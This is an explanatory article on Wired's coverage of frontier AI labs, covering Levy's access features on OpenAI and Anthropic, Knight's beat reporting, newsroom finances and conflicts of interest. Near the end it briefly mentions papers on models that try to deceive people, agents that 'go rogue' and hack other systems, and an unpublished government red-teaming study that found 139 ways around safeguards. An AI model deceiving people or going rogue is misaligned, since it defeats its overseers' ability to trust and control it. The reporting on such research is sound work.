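# Wired's reporting on frontier AI labs: Steven Levy, Will Knight and colleagues

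## Who are Wired's AI reporters, and how do they get their stories?

Wired is an American technology magazine and website owned by the publisher Condé Nast. Since 2023 its reporters have followed the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind. Much of the coverage is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that, as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) defines it, "can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task". Other definitions exist, and people in the field still argue over whether anyone will ever build one.

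Steven Levy, Will Knight, Kylie Robison and Maxwell Zeff are the recurring names in the coverage. The descriptions of their Wired stories here come from interviews with the reporters and from other outlets' accounts, not from the articles themselves.

### The reporters

Levy, the magazine's editor at large, has covered technology since 1982, when Rolling Stone ran his story about computer hackers. He expanded it into the book *Hackers* (1984), a history of the early computer underground. He joined Newsweek in 1995 and Wired in 2008. His eight books include *In the Plex* (2011), on Google, and *Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020). At Wired he has profiled both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was still writing for the magazine in June 2026, when it ran his story about the sale of the answer to Kryptos, the coded sculpture at the CIA.

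Knight came to AI through science journalism. He moved from New Scientist, the British weekly, to MIT Technology Review in 2008, according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight*, an author page that lists his stories there up to October 2019. His headlines from his last months there covered military AI that an adversary could easily fool, social networks unready for fake videos of presidential candidates, and a self-riding bicycle as a sign of China's progress in AI chips. Stanford HAI's *Will Knight*, an undated profile from the university's AI institute, lists him as a senior writer at Wired.

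Robison and Zeff cover the companies as businesses. Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, announced Robison's appointment in an April 2025 staff memo, which Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reprinted in *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent* (Roush, 2025). Her job was to cover "what goes on inside the companies", and Barrett promised a newsletter of scoops about OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. He also described how Wired divided the subject, with Knight covering the future of AI, Kate Knibbs covering AI and copyright, and Reece Rogers covering consumer products.

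Robison stayed at Wired for about five months. Roush (2025) reported in *Senior correspondent Robison departs Wired* that by September 30 she had left to write on her own site. She now works at Core Memory, a technology publication, and still covers at least part of her old beat. Her subjects there include OpenAI's restructuring, according to Core Memory's *Kylie Robison*. Zeff started on November 17 as a senior writer on the business of AI. He came from TechCrunch and had earlier covered AI policy for Gizmodo. Barrett praised him above all for his scoops, in a memo that Roush (2025) printed in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*.

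The business desk has kept growing since. Sophie Kleeman joined from Business Insider as a senior editor in spring 2026, according to Roush (2026) in *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg*. Zoë Schiffer, to whom Robison had reported, was still managing the desk's editors at the time. Kate Taylor joined on July 1 to write short news stories and investigative features about how AI is changing employment, according to Roush (2026) in *Wired hires Taylor as senior writer*.

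### Three ways of getting a story

Levy's profiles of the labs are access features, long articles based on interviews and time spent at a company with its cooperation. The company supplies most of the material and has a large say in whom the reporter meets, and in return it gets to tell its side. Levy told CJR in May 2025 that AI companies "want their stories told". He thinks letting a journalist in helps them, up to a point, because their work is "pretty scary". At Anthropic he sat in on meetings and interviewed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times.

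A company can cooperate with a reporter without controlling the story. For a 2024 story about Microsoft's revival, Levy pitched the idea to the company, which invited him in. He then asked for interviews about conduct that regulators were examining. The European Commission was investigating Microsoft's treatment of Slack, a maker of workplace chat software, and the US Federal Trade Commission was studying other behavior. Levy said the finished piece was mostly about success but included material Microsoft would not have chosen, and that the company had no say in what went in.

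A company that gives a reporter access can always decline next time. When Levy's Facebook book came out in 2020, Facebook told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again. As of May 2025 he had not interviewed Mark Zuckerberg since. Even a fair account, then, can end a reporter's access, and access is harder to get than it used to be. In 1984 Levy could phone Microsoft, say he was coming and talk to Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates with no press officer in the room. Now, he said, the head of a four-person startup may have a PR firm that wants to sit in. When access is this scarce, a reporter has more to lose by offending a company that still grants it, whatever the reporter's intentions.

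Readers can check much of a feature based on inside access. The people quoted are usually named, and executives can complain publicly if they are misquoted. Former employees and rivals can contradict what the executives said. But outsiders can't check which meetings the reporter didn't see, or how his presence affected people's behavior. Levy partly addresses this by also interviewing outsiders and critics, and he defends the bargain by arguing that critics can use the detail too.

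Knight is a beat reporter who covers one subject regularly over years, drawing on papers, researchers and officials. Researchers talk because they want colleagues and funders to notice their results, and officials because they want support for their policies. But readers can check this kind of reporting much more easily, because the paper or draft rule is often public. They can also go back to what a reporter treated as important in 2019 and see how it turned out.

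Few general readers can judge a machine-learning paper, so they depend on the reporter to know which results matter. Frontier labs also choose which of their research to publish, so a reporter who relies only on published work can get every fact right and still miss what a lab withheld.

Leak-based reports, which rest on internal documents or on staff who speak without being named, cover that gap. This method is the closest to the job Wired hired Robison, and later Zeff, to do. A source may be alarmed by something the company is doing, want to reopen in public an argument they lost inside it, or have a grudge. Readers usually don't know the source's motive, though the reporter usually does, so leaks are the hardest of these stories to judge on the day they appear. In a typical case, Robison reported at The Verge in April 2025 that OpenAI was building a social network, and readers could do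 little except wait for a product, a company statement or a second outlet with its own sources.

In practice one person may do all of this. When Wired advertised for a chief business correspondent in March 2026, it asked for at least six stories a month, ranging from quick scoops to longer work, as well as features and appearances on video and at live events. The advertisement, which Roush (2026) reproduced in *Wired seeks a chief business correspondent*, also called for "deep and extensive sourcing within the tech world". Combining these duties is awkward because a correspondent who publishes a company's internal messages one month may need to interview its chief executive the next.

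### The newsroom and its income

Katie Drummond, the global editorial director, joined from Vice in August 2023 and has pushed Wired toward breaking news. She told Tobitt (2026), in an interview for the Press Gazette article *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition*, that her idea is "Story Zero", which means reporting a story "before anyone knows there's a story to tell". In politics, security and business, she said, that means scoops.

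Drummond runs an editorial staff of around 120 people worldwide and planned to add at least 10 percent in 2026. But the London team roughly halved within a year. Seven journalists left that office at the end of 2025, including the science editor and the senior business editor. Drummond expects to rebuild the team.

Her plan centers on subscriptions. A Wired spokesperson told Tobitt that the number of people subscribing directly through Wired rose 20 percent in 2025 and that the magazine added more than 200,000 new paying subscribers. US subscription revenue rose 24 percent. The Alliance for Audited Media, which checks publishers' circulation, counted 482,935 print and digital subscriptions in the second half of 2025, 58 percent of them digital only. If these numbers cover roughly the same readers, a 20 percent rise to about 483,000 is a net gain of only about 80,000, so the 200,000 must be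 a gross figure, and many of the new subscribers replaced people who had left.

Casual readership has meanwhile shrunk. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put visits to Wired's site in February 2026 at 14.5 million, the lowest in three years and 32 percent below the year before. Drummond credits the growth of 2025 to the journalism, mainly reporting on the government cuts led by Elon Musk, but also stories about Meta and the labs' competition for AI talent. Dependence on subscribers gives Wired some protection from advertisers. With fewer casual readers, it also gives the magazine good reason to favor exclusives, and an exclusive about turmoil inside a famous company probably sells more subscriptions than a careful account of a safety paper.

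### Ties to the AI companies

On August 20, 2024, Condé Nast and OpenAI announced a multiyear partnership. OpenAI (2024) said it would display content from Wired and other Condé Nast titles in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, its search prototype at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast, OpenAI Strike Multiyear Partnership in New AI Deal* (2024) reported that OpenAI may also use Condé Nast's content to train its models. OpenAI did not mention training in its announcement.

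OpenAI and Condé Nast did not disclose the terms of their deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024). The closest public figure for the price comes from The Information, which reported that OpenAI was offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Semafor's *OpenAI strikes content deal with Condé Nast* (2024) repeated that report.

In a memo to staff, which Condé Nast (2024) released, its chief executive, Roger Lynch, wrote that technology companies had eroded publishers' income for a decade and that the deal with OpenAI "begins to make up for some of that revenue". He also praised OpenAI for taking publishers' rights seriously, a central issue in the dispute over AI and copyright that Knibbs covers for Wired. Wired's owner therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The most likely bias would be softer treatment of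 OpenAI or harsher treatment of its competitors, and it could arise without any instruction if an editor hesitated over a story.

None of these accounts of the deal shows that this has happened. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Lynch's memo mentions any condition on coverage, though the contract is private. Eight months after the signing, Barrett hired Robison to get scoops from inside the AI companies, and he listed OpenAI first. That is weak evidence against a quiet retreat, because a hiring memo cannot show which stories editors later dropped. A proper test would compare Wired's treatment of OpenAI before and after August 2024 with its treatment of labs that had no such contract.

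Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization that has sued two companies he has profiled. The Guild and more than a dozen authors sued OpenAI in September 2023 and added Microsoft as a defendant that December. Levy told CJR that he did not vote when the council decided on the suit, "because I write about these places".

He abstained from the decision but was not neutral on the question. In the same interview he said that "there has to be money passing hands" for the use of books in training, and that companies planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers could surely find some billions for the data. He has written eight books, so he could benefit personally from a general rule that AI companies must pay writers. He was cautious about the suit's chances, calling it "a jump ball" and recalling that authors and publishers had lost their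 earlier case over Google's book scanning. Any bias from this interest would make him harder on OpenAI and Microsoft, whereas the usual complaint about access journalism is that it makes reporters too soft on the companies they cover. His abstention and his remarks to CJR show that he has the interest, but they are not evidence that it changed a story.

The case still matters to both companies. According to the Authors Guild (2026), the plaintiffs asked the federal court in New York on September 4, 2026, to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed copyright by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. They also asked it to reject the defense of fair use, which allows some copying without permission under American law. The defendants filed their own motions, and written arguments were scheduled to continue until early November.

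Wired's entanglement with Google is less obvious because it involves no contract or lawsuit. Google owns Google DeepMind, and its search engine is one of the main ways readers reach Wired. Tobitt reported that Similarweb attributed 48 percent of the site's traffic to unpaid search results. Publishers blame Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, for a loss of visitors. Drummond disputes one outside estimate that Wired's US search traffic had fallen 62 percent since November 2024, but she agrees that the change has hurt the magazine, most of all in its product reviews, which earn money when readers shop. She said Google "couldn't care less if Wired or any other publisher lives or dies". Drummond therefore has a commercial grievance against a company whose coverage she oversees, and she has stated it publicly, so readers can take it into account.

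## What did Steven Levy learn inside OpenAI and Anthropic?

Levy wrote two big features on frontier labs, published eighteen months apart. Wired put the first, *What OpenAI Really Wants*, on the cover of its October 2023 issue, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second, about Anthropic, came out in March 2025. Both labs gave Levy access, and in later interviews he discussed his findings and defended his reporting methods.

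### OpenAI in 2023

Levy had known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for some time before he reported the feature. In a September 2023 interview about the piece, he told the newsletter C_NCENTRATE that Altman had settled at an early age on a vision of technology making a better future and had "a single-minded commitment" to pursuing it. Levy also said Altman was mature enough to sit through things that bored him if the mission required it.

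Altman had recently toured the world to meet political leaders, and the interviewer wondered whether the trip had been "all smoke and handshakes", since no government seemed to know what AI companies should be allowed to do. Levy thought that made the trip worthwhile, because Altman could put his case to leaders who hadn't yet made up their minds. Altman also met hundreds of developers who might build on OpenAI's models, and the press was mostly friendly. This is a shrewd account of what OpenAI got out of the tour, but Levy didn't discuss whether the governments got anything out of it.

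In a revealing parenthetical in the feature, Levy wrote that the "build AGI" part of OpenAI's mission excited its researchers more than the "make it safe" part, as conversations in the office café would confirm. When C_NCENTRATE asked about this, he partly defended the staff, saying they did think about consequences and put a lot of effort into safety, but that the idea of superintelligence "gets their blood hot". He added, more harshly, that some people at OpenAI and other labs believe there is a real chance that AGI will wipe out humanity and "have decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk".

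Levy also pressed Altman to be specific about AGI. Altman gave answers that were "vague by his own admission", which Levy printed. Altman may not have been dodging the question, since Karen Hao, a reporter who had profiled the company a few years earlier, recalled in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* a running joke that every employee would give a different answer about what AGI was. If so, his vague answers were worth printing because they suggested that OpenAI had no agreed test for whether it had reached its goal.

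Levy was more accepting of OpenAI's account of how it handled danger. He said the company had known since GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, that simply releasing its models might be unwise, and that it was testing each new one more heavily. It also believed that letting many people use a model would expose weaknesses it could then fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* later used the same history to criticize Altman, who warned in 2019 that the full GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and a few years later gave the public far more capable models for free. The two accounts are compatible, though The Decoder emphasized the change itself and Levy included the company's reason for it.

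### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The Anthropic feature ran on March 28, 2025, under the headline *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*. In notes titled *WIRED coverage of Anthropic's ambitions*, a reader, jsr6720, highlighted the feature's short history of the founders' split from OpenAI and the role of Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy and looks after Claude's personality. She had concluded that an AI should be flexible and not come across as morally rigid.

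Levy told CJR that he has "an ironclad rule" that what he finds inside a place is always more interesting than what he expected. While spending time at Anthropic and sitting in on meetings, he was surprised by how often the staff brought up Claude. CJR's interviewer remembered the feature for showing that Anthropic treated Claude "sort of as another employee".

The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* reports much the same thing, with its own details of life in Anthropic's office. It describes Claude as the company's "collaborator, friend, experimental patient", among other things. This makes it less likely that anyone staged the habit for Levy. The habit is also very good advertising, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and its employees were showing those customers how to work with the product.

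The New Yorker's writer was more willing to challenge the company. The writer reported a claim by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that none of the founders had wanted to start a company, then remarked that such claims "seem a little silly in retrospect" for a business valued at $350 billion. But the origin story has lasted. After Anthropic completed a record-breaking stock market listing, Roose and Newton (2026) looked back in *Machine Gods* on a cramped office of fewer than 200 people who obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought.

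Levy wrote about Anthropic again in February 2026, in *AI Safety Meets the War Machine*, published in his newsletter, Backchannel. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which used Claude on classified networks under a contract worth roughly $200 million. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human oversight, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits. At the end of the month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government typically uses against foreign companies.

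In WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), Levy explained how the quarrel may have started. Palantir, a data company that uses Claude in its military software, told Anthropic that US forces had used the model in the raid that removed Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela. People at Palantir apparently thought Anthropic's response showed misgivings, and they told the Pentagon. Levy told listeners that Anthropic denies this. His willingness to air the story anyway is some evidence that he wasn't acting as the company's spokesman.

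Three days later, in WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*, he went further and named Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Google, as companies that try to make AI safe while racing each other to AGI. Winning, he said, is "more important to them, I think, in the priorities than doing it safely". That is a severe judgment on a company whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough, and who hoped to draw other labs into what they call a "race to the top". His access in 2025 hadn't stopped him from criticizing the company. He was kinder to Anthropic about the Pentagon dispute, telling WBUR that the government was trying to "end you as a company".

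### The objection to access features

Some journalists think coverage of AI companies spreads the companies' own story unless it criticizes them or exposes wrongdoing. They also worry that reporters who repeat executives' claims feed the hype. CJR's interviewer raised these concerns with Levy and asked how he dealt with them.

Levy began by saying that he doesn't think AI is overhyped. He accepts that its dangers are real and that not all of it is good, but he doesn't need a publicist to tell him that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are a big deal, because anyone who uses them can see them do things that computers couldn't do a few years ago. When a company lets him in, he gives it a fair hearing and tells it openly where the article is going. He talks to critics too, but he doesn't think such a feature should be "a giant editorial attacking the sector".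 He thinks it should record who the people at the company are and how they work, so that critics can later point to what they told him. Readers on any side of the argument about AI can take what they want from it.

Levy was right about the technology, and progress since 2025 has strengthened his case. But a lab also wants people to believe claims about itself that nobody can check by trying its chatbot, such as that its leaders are honest and would put safety ahead of money. Even a sincere message about safety can help sales, as Fortune (2026) pointed out about the long essay on the dangers of AI that Dario Amodei published in January. Many of the steps Anthropic takes to prevent catastrophes also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which is what business customers want. A reporter who accurately relays Amodei's worries is therefore also doing some of Anthropic's marketing.

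OpenAI's version of this message was already circulating in 2023. *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (Andersen, 2023), The Atlantic's own access feature that September, opens with Altman at headquarters describing a dangerous AI that his company had built and would never release. The anecdote may well be true, but Altman chose to tell it, and it makes OpenAI look powerful enough to build such a system and responsible enough to withhold it.

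Critics outside a lab can help a reporter only so much, because they seldom know what is happening inside it. Interviewing more employees also has limits, because those who agree may not have formed their opinions independently. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, describes how Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests".

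Levy's claim that critics can use his details holds up better. C_NCENTRATE's interviewer used the aside about the café, which no press release would have contained, to ask whether OpenAI could ever be ethical if its developers simply wanted to push boundaries. Levy also told CJR that the unwelcome material in his 2024 story about Microsoft gave "the whole package credibility". He is probably right, though this also helps the company, since readers who see some criticism will trust the favorable parts more.

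### Karen Hao's visit to OpenAI

Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, well before Levy's feature, for a profile that MIT Technology Review published the next year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that advertised its openness, and she expected a welcome. Instead, she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, it tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. Early in her first meeting, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the company day to day, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. She considered it a softball question, but Brockman paused for about 12 seconds.

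That made her ask more questions. She interviewed nearly three dozen people in and around the company, many of whom would not let her use their names. She concluded that OpenAI's public story had drifted far from what it was doing, and that the story was bringing in support and money. She thought she had been "quite nice to them". OpenAI stopped giving her interviews. She later learned that Altman had emailed the staff to say that the article was bad and would hurt fundraising, but that a public fight would only give her more attention.

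Access doesn't force a reporter to be gentle. Hao was early in her career and, by her own account, didn't understand "the game of access journalism", so she wrote down what she saw. OpenAI's response is more worrying for readers. It shut out Hao and later gave access to Levy, who told CJR that his "reputation for telling fair stories" gave him an advantage with the labs. He may fully deserve that reputation, but if labs admit the reporters they expect to be fair and exclude those who have displeased them, the coverage as a whole will favor the labs even if no reporter softens a sentence. Hao believes access journalism is still very common, partly because publications short of money need the scoops that companies hand out.

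### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Its headline was a question about whether the public could trust him, and it ran to 16,000 words, according to the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters also had access to Altman, who gave them numerous interviews over more than a year and a half, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

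Tech Brew reported that the investigation also drew on secret memos Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. One memo begins with a list of things that Altman does in "a consistent pattern", starting with "Lying".

Amodei's notes include the kind of detail that interviews tend to miss. He had pushed for a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and give that rival its resources. This was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. A visiting reporter could easily have heard about the clause, because it reflected well on OpenAI, but was much less likely to hear about the veto. According to Tech Brew, these documents had stayed undisclosed until the investigation. Levy had interviewed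 Amodei repeatedly for the 2025 feature and had written there about the break with OpenAI, but the notes remained unpublished.

Documents also have problems as sources. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei both left to start AI companies. Both now have a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation, although Amodei wrote his notes before he became a competitor. One of the sharpest quotations is also disputed. The New Yorker reported that Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator and once had Altman run it, told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied that he had been talking only about whether the firm's partners were happy, and denied removing Altman. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, admired the research but found no "smoking gun" about Altman's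 honesty, though he still came away sure that Altman is "not a man of great integrity".

Hao's criticism of the focus on leaders' character applies to both Levy and The New Yorker. She thinks character matters, and she interviewed more than 250 people for her own book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*. But she told Cadwalladr that people can become obsessed with whether a leader is good or bad, as if swapping one for another would solve the problem. She thinks the problem is that a few people make decisions for billions who have no formal way to hold them to account. A profile is poorly suited to examining that, however well its author gets on with the subject.

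### What Levy's access missed in 2023

On November 17, 2023, about two months after Levy's feature came out, OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, the directors had concluded from an internal review that he was not "consistently candid in his communications" with them. The Information also reported that day that the company's leaders had been split over AI safety. Altman was chief executive again within a week, after a staff revolt that Olson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*.

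How badly this reflects on the feature depends on why the board acted. Within three days, Hao and Charlie Warzel had published an account in The Atlantic. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of deep disagreements between people who wanted to bring products to market quickly and people who wanted more safety research and caution. If that theory is right, Levy had noticed part of the problem in the café, where he saw which half of the mission excited the researchers, though he mentioned it only in a parenthesis.

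The board explained the firing by questioning Altman's honesty, and Levy's access seems to have revealed much less about that. Nothing he told C_NCENTRATE that September hints that directors distrusted Altman. Levy doesn't deserve much blame for this. The Information reported that the firing shocked employees, so the people he met in the café could hardly have warned him, and the few who knew had good reason not to confide in a guest of the company.

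Interviewing Altman may have been an especially bad way to find out. A board member told The New Yorker, in a passage that Daring Fireball reproduces, that Altman has a strong desire "to be liked in any given interaction" and an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for what may follow from deceiving people. If that is even half true, he would interview very well but mislead the interviewer. Most of the people The New Yorker spoke to saw a "relentless will to power" in him, while Levy had seen single-minded commitment to a mission. Levy, as a visitor, and colleagues who had lost arguments with Altman could have been describing the same trait.

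Levy's remark that OpenAI was putting a lot of effort into safety has also held up poorly. In mid-2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, a new group working on how to control AI smarter than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The team was about two months old when Levy's feature appeared, so he could see that people were working on safety but couldn't have known how much computing power they would get.

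Hao was better placed that November, although OpenAI had refused her interviews for years. She was already working on her book, and told Tech Policy Press she was now a contributing writer for The Atlantic, which had run Andersen's access feature two months earlier. Willison found details in her account with Warzel that he had seen nowhere else. Outsiders still can't check these accounts against an official one, because the independent investigation into the allegations behind the firing never produced a written report.

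## What has Will Knight reported about AI research and policy?

Knight's beat reporting depends far less on a lab's permission than Levy's features do. Before he joined Wired, he used a published paper to raise one of the biggest questions on his beat, which was how the most advanced algorithms worked. He argued in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), an article for MIT Technology Review, that nobody really knew. These algorithms relied on deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple units learns from examples instead of following written rules. Companies hoped to use deep learning to diagnose diseases and make million-dollar trades, but Knight thought they shouldn't do so until its makers understood it better.

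### Deep Patient

His most memorable example was Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, built to predict illness (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016). The researchers reduced each patient's record to counts of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab tests, plus a summary of the doctors' notes. Then they trained a network on about 700,000 patients by blanking out random entries and making the network fill them in. To do this well, it had to learn which entries tend to occur together in a medical history. The trained network described each patient with 500 numbers instead of about 41,000 possible entries. A second program, trained on 200,000 other patients, turned those numbers into a probability for each of 78 diseases.

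The team then tried the system on 76,214 new patients and compared its predictions with the next year's diagnoses. Their main measure was the chance that it would rank a patient who went on to develop a disease above one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, against 0.659 when the second program worked directly from the records. Joel Dudley, who led the project, said that other methods were pretty good but "this was just way better". Mount Sinai repeated the remark in its summary of Knight's article, *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*.

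Dudley couldn't explain why Deep Patient worked. He was most puzzled by how well it predicted schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. "We can build these models," he told Knight, "but we don't know how they work." The design firm Big Medium quoted the passage on its blog. Each of the 500 numbers combines many entries from the record, so a doctor can't interpret any of them as a symptom or a drug.

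Miotto and colleagues had themselves acknowledged near the end of their journal article that the network's features were "not easily interpretable", and had proposed adding a tool to show doctors what drove each prediction. Knight explained to general readers why this limitation should worry them.

The paper also makes the schizophrenia result look a little less mysterious. Deep Patient scored 0.853 on the disease, but the plain records already gave 0.791, so most of the predictive ability didn't come from the network. Knight's case is stronger because the researchers counted how often doctors had ordered each lab test but left out the results. Doctors often order a test because they suspect something, so the system may have been partly predicting from their suspicions, and a hospital couldn't easily tell without an explanation.

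Knight included an objection from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming. Clune said that people's explanations of their own behavior are probably incomplete too, and that part of any intelligence may be impossible to explain rationally. That is a good reason not to demand a full explanation of every decision, but a doctor about to change a prescription needs much less, perhaps only to know which parts of the patient's record affected the decision.

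In October 2026, researchers were still arguing about how to interpret neural networks, though the industry had already put deep learning nearly everywhere. For years they had struggled to interpret a network's units, or neurons, because the same one might respond to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee now at the startup Goodfire, disputed this in an essay of nearly 26,000 words. He argued that neurons are "clean" after all and that researchers may be able to see how a model thinks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Altman was among those who praised the essay, but treats its claim as unproven.

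### Knight's views in 2023

In October 2023 Knight discussed his AI coverage on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs. He had covered AI for over a decade and thought people kept mistaking narrow skills for the beginnings of a giant brain. They did so when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and again with later game-playing machines. He thought ChatGPT was even more likely to mislead them because people naturally assume there is a mind behind fluent language.

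Knight distrusted forecasts for the same reason. Many people in the field expected recent progress to continue until machines matched or surpassed humans, but he didn't think that followed. He had a hunch that a lot was still missing, and that more data and computing power alone wouldn't supply it. He also said he "would not bet on that".

He was wise not to, because progress has continued rapidly, and the people who extrapolated in 2023 have so far been closer to right. When Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model in December, it also published scores for competitors' models. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 6.3 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 67.9 percent. On private tasks from Amazon's businesses, Anthropic's Opus models improved from 40.8 to 85.3 percent in one generation.

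The narrower hunch about scale is harder to judge because no lab relied on scale alone. Labs also trained their models by trial and error to reason at length and use tools. Knight may have been right about scale, but the question no longer matters much.

Knight also complained that talk of superintelligence was pushing aside people who worked on bias and misinformation, problems for which companies could already be held to account. At the time, the British government was about to host a summit largely about long-term, existential risks. He was right that the nearer problems would lose attention, but wrong about what would displace them. In February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. Washington was moving in the same direction, with officials talking far more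 about innovation and economic competition than about superintelligence.

Knight seemed more concerned about persuasion than about the other neglected dangers. OpenAI had improved ChatGPT by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they liked. He saw no reason a company couldn't use the same process to make a model convincing about a product or a political position. He thought governments could do it too, so subtly that nobody would recognize a misinformation campaign. Experiments have since shown that talking to a chatbot can change people's political opinions, but the evidence is much stronger for open argument than for the slow, hidden influence he described.

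Some papers had described models that tried to deceive people, and he also wanted to know whether this was a real problem and whether developers could easily fix it. He thought such details deserved far more attention than general talk of extinction, and he was right. By October 2026, Landymore could mention agents that "go rogue" and hack other systems as a familiar problem, one that AI executives hoped research like Cammarata's would finally explain. But these failures also make his distinction between present harms and long-term dangers harder to maintain, because the loss of control that sounded remote in 2023 had begun to happen on a small scale.

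Knight was most pessimistic about regulation. He said much of it "just feels like theater". He expected slightly stricter rules from the European Union and little from the United States, where officials saw AI as an enormous advantage for the economy and the military and wanted it "to take off". He had seen the military side firsthand while reporting a 2023 feature on the US Navy's tests of cheap autonomous vessels and AI in the Gulf of Oman. He found that some people in the Pentagon wanted China to believe they were racing to adopt AI, although it often wasn't useful.

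Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that same month, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so Knight's doubts about lasting rules look sound. Knight expected a hands-off government, though, and didn't foresee how hard it might press an individual lab. In the dispute that Levy covered in February 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on military use, which fits Knight's account of what officials want.

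### New instructions from Washington

In March 2025 Knight reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's outside partners a revised research agreement. NIST had removed mentions of AI safety and fairness, and it asked the partners to reduce ideological bias in models for the sake of "human flourishing" and economic competitiveness.

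The wording was the best evidence of where the change came from. The 2024 Republican platform, which The National (2026) quotes, had promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The institute was already in trouble when the agreement went out. In February, Fortune had discussed the possibility that it would be gutted, and remarked that this would seem odd, given that the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing.

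NIST later made the change of direction official. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside partners, citing the group's "newly expanded goals". NIST said that it would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms.

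Readers had few other ways to find out what NIST's AI consortium was doing, and in such a case a leaked document is more useful than an interview with an official. The consortium had grown to about 280 organizations, yet NIST had never published records of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The new agreement didn't end all work that people would call safety. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group will work with a research agency that serves US intelligence to find remedies for misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models, so that analysts can rely on the models.

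### The unpublished red-teaming study

Knight had also told the Carnegie Council that companies claiming to have perhaps the most powerful technology in history should let outsiders examine it. Keeping it closed, he said, "does not feel like science". In August 2025 he reported that outsiders had examined several AI systems with the government's help, and that the government had never released the results.

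The exercise took place at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. About 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. Their targets included Meta's Llama model and a Synthesia program that makes video avatars. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retold Knight's story. They also tried out NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

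People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies was "very difficult" even under Biden. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

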